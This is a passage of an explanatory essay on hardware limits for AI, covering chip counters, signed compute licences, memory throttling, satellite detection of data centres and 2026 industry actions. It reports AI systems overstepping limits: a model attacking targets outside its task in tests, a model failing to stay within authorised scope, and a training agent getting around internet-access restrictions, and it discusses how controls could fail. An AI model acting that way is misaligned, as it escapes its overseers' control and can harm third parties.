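Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in April 2026, when his paper appeared, the counters would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already contain counters, but these were made to help engineers find faults, and someone with access to the chip's basic software could tamper with them.

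None of these designs measures intelligence. A chip can count the operations a model performs, but the count is the same whether the model is writing nonsense or planning a bank fraud. Checking the model's architecture would not show how intelligent it is either, since Maia-3 and the superhuman chess engine Leela can have the same architecture.

A chip could still limit how much one system does. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a signed licence for each AI agent, with a budget in operations, tokens, running time or uses of tools. The chip would check the licence without a network connection and stop when the budget ran out. Suppose an agent's daily budget were 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, as many as a brain does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On hardware running at Aguirre's cap, the agent could use up that budget in less than a second. A human-level limit would therefore need to restrict speed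 as well as the daily total.

Speed limits in hardware look feasible. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran calculations typical of language models. Cutting a resource to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%. Shrinking one part of the memory slowed the reading of a prompt but hardly affected the writing of an answer, while adding delays to the same memory did the reverse. A supervisor could use this to make a model read at a human pace, which a delay before each answer does not do.

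An 80% cut might not be enough to slow a model to human speed. A model that writes 4,500 words a minute would still write 900, more than seven times as fast as a good typist, and matching the typist would take a cut of 97%. Ma and colleagues also intend their method for emergencies, so the chip would run at full speed until another system detected a threat. They note that an AI on a slowed chip either gives answers of the same quality more slowly or keeps its speed by switching to a weaker model. Throttling therefore lowers the quality of answers only if the owner chooses to keep the speed.

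Any such limit also has to be enforced on every relevant chip. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements. Five would restrict the connections between chips, but only two would restrict how fast the chips calculate. They conclude that governments could probably control the chips they know about and track new ones, because so few companies make them. Finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted amount of computation falls.

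Satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, which hold about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. One H100 runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, enough to match the central estimate for a human brain, and accounts for one kilowatt of those 10 megawatts. Three RTX 4090 gaming cards would also be enough, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer cards out of their analysis. A government could therefore use satellite detection to enforce a cap on projects with the computing power of 10,000 brains, but not on a machine with the computing power of one brain.

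### What developers and governments did in 2026

Developers restricted access to their most capable systems in 2026, but did not hold the systems themselves to human level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability in the company's safety rules. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that when AISI tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, although nobody had asked it to.

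This approach gives up much less usefulness than artificial stupidity does, because most customers never need to attack a computer. But it leaves the dangerous ability inside the model, where a thief or a dishonest employee could reach it.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A shelved model keeps all its ability, but only the developer's staff can use it. Shelving therefore protects the public from misuse, but is little help against a model that might escape from the developer's computers.

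Pauses in training come closer to a limit on general ability, because a model does not improve while nobody trains it. In August, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access, the company said it would pause further training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which they used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause left the models at the level they had reached, which was already above human level on many tasks.

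One company made these decisions, and competition can lead a company to reverse them, which is the problem the LessWrong reader raised in 2018. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

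On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures govern how a company supervises its work but don't limit what a model can do. The accord is voluntary, and a company that broke it would risk its reputation but face no legal penalty.
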